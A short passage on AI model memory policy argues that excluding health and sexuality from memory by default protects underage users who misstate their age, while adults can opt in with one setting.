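A company can avoid part of the problem of identifying young users by choosing memory limits that it could apply to everyone. If an assistant left health and sexuality out of memory by default, an adult who wanted them included would have to change a setting once. The default would also cover a 13-year-old who had registered as 19.
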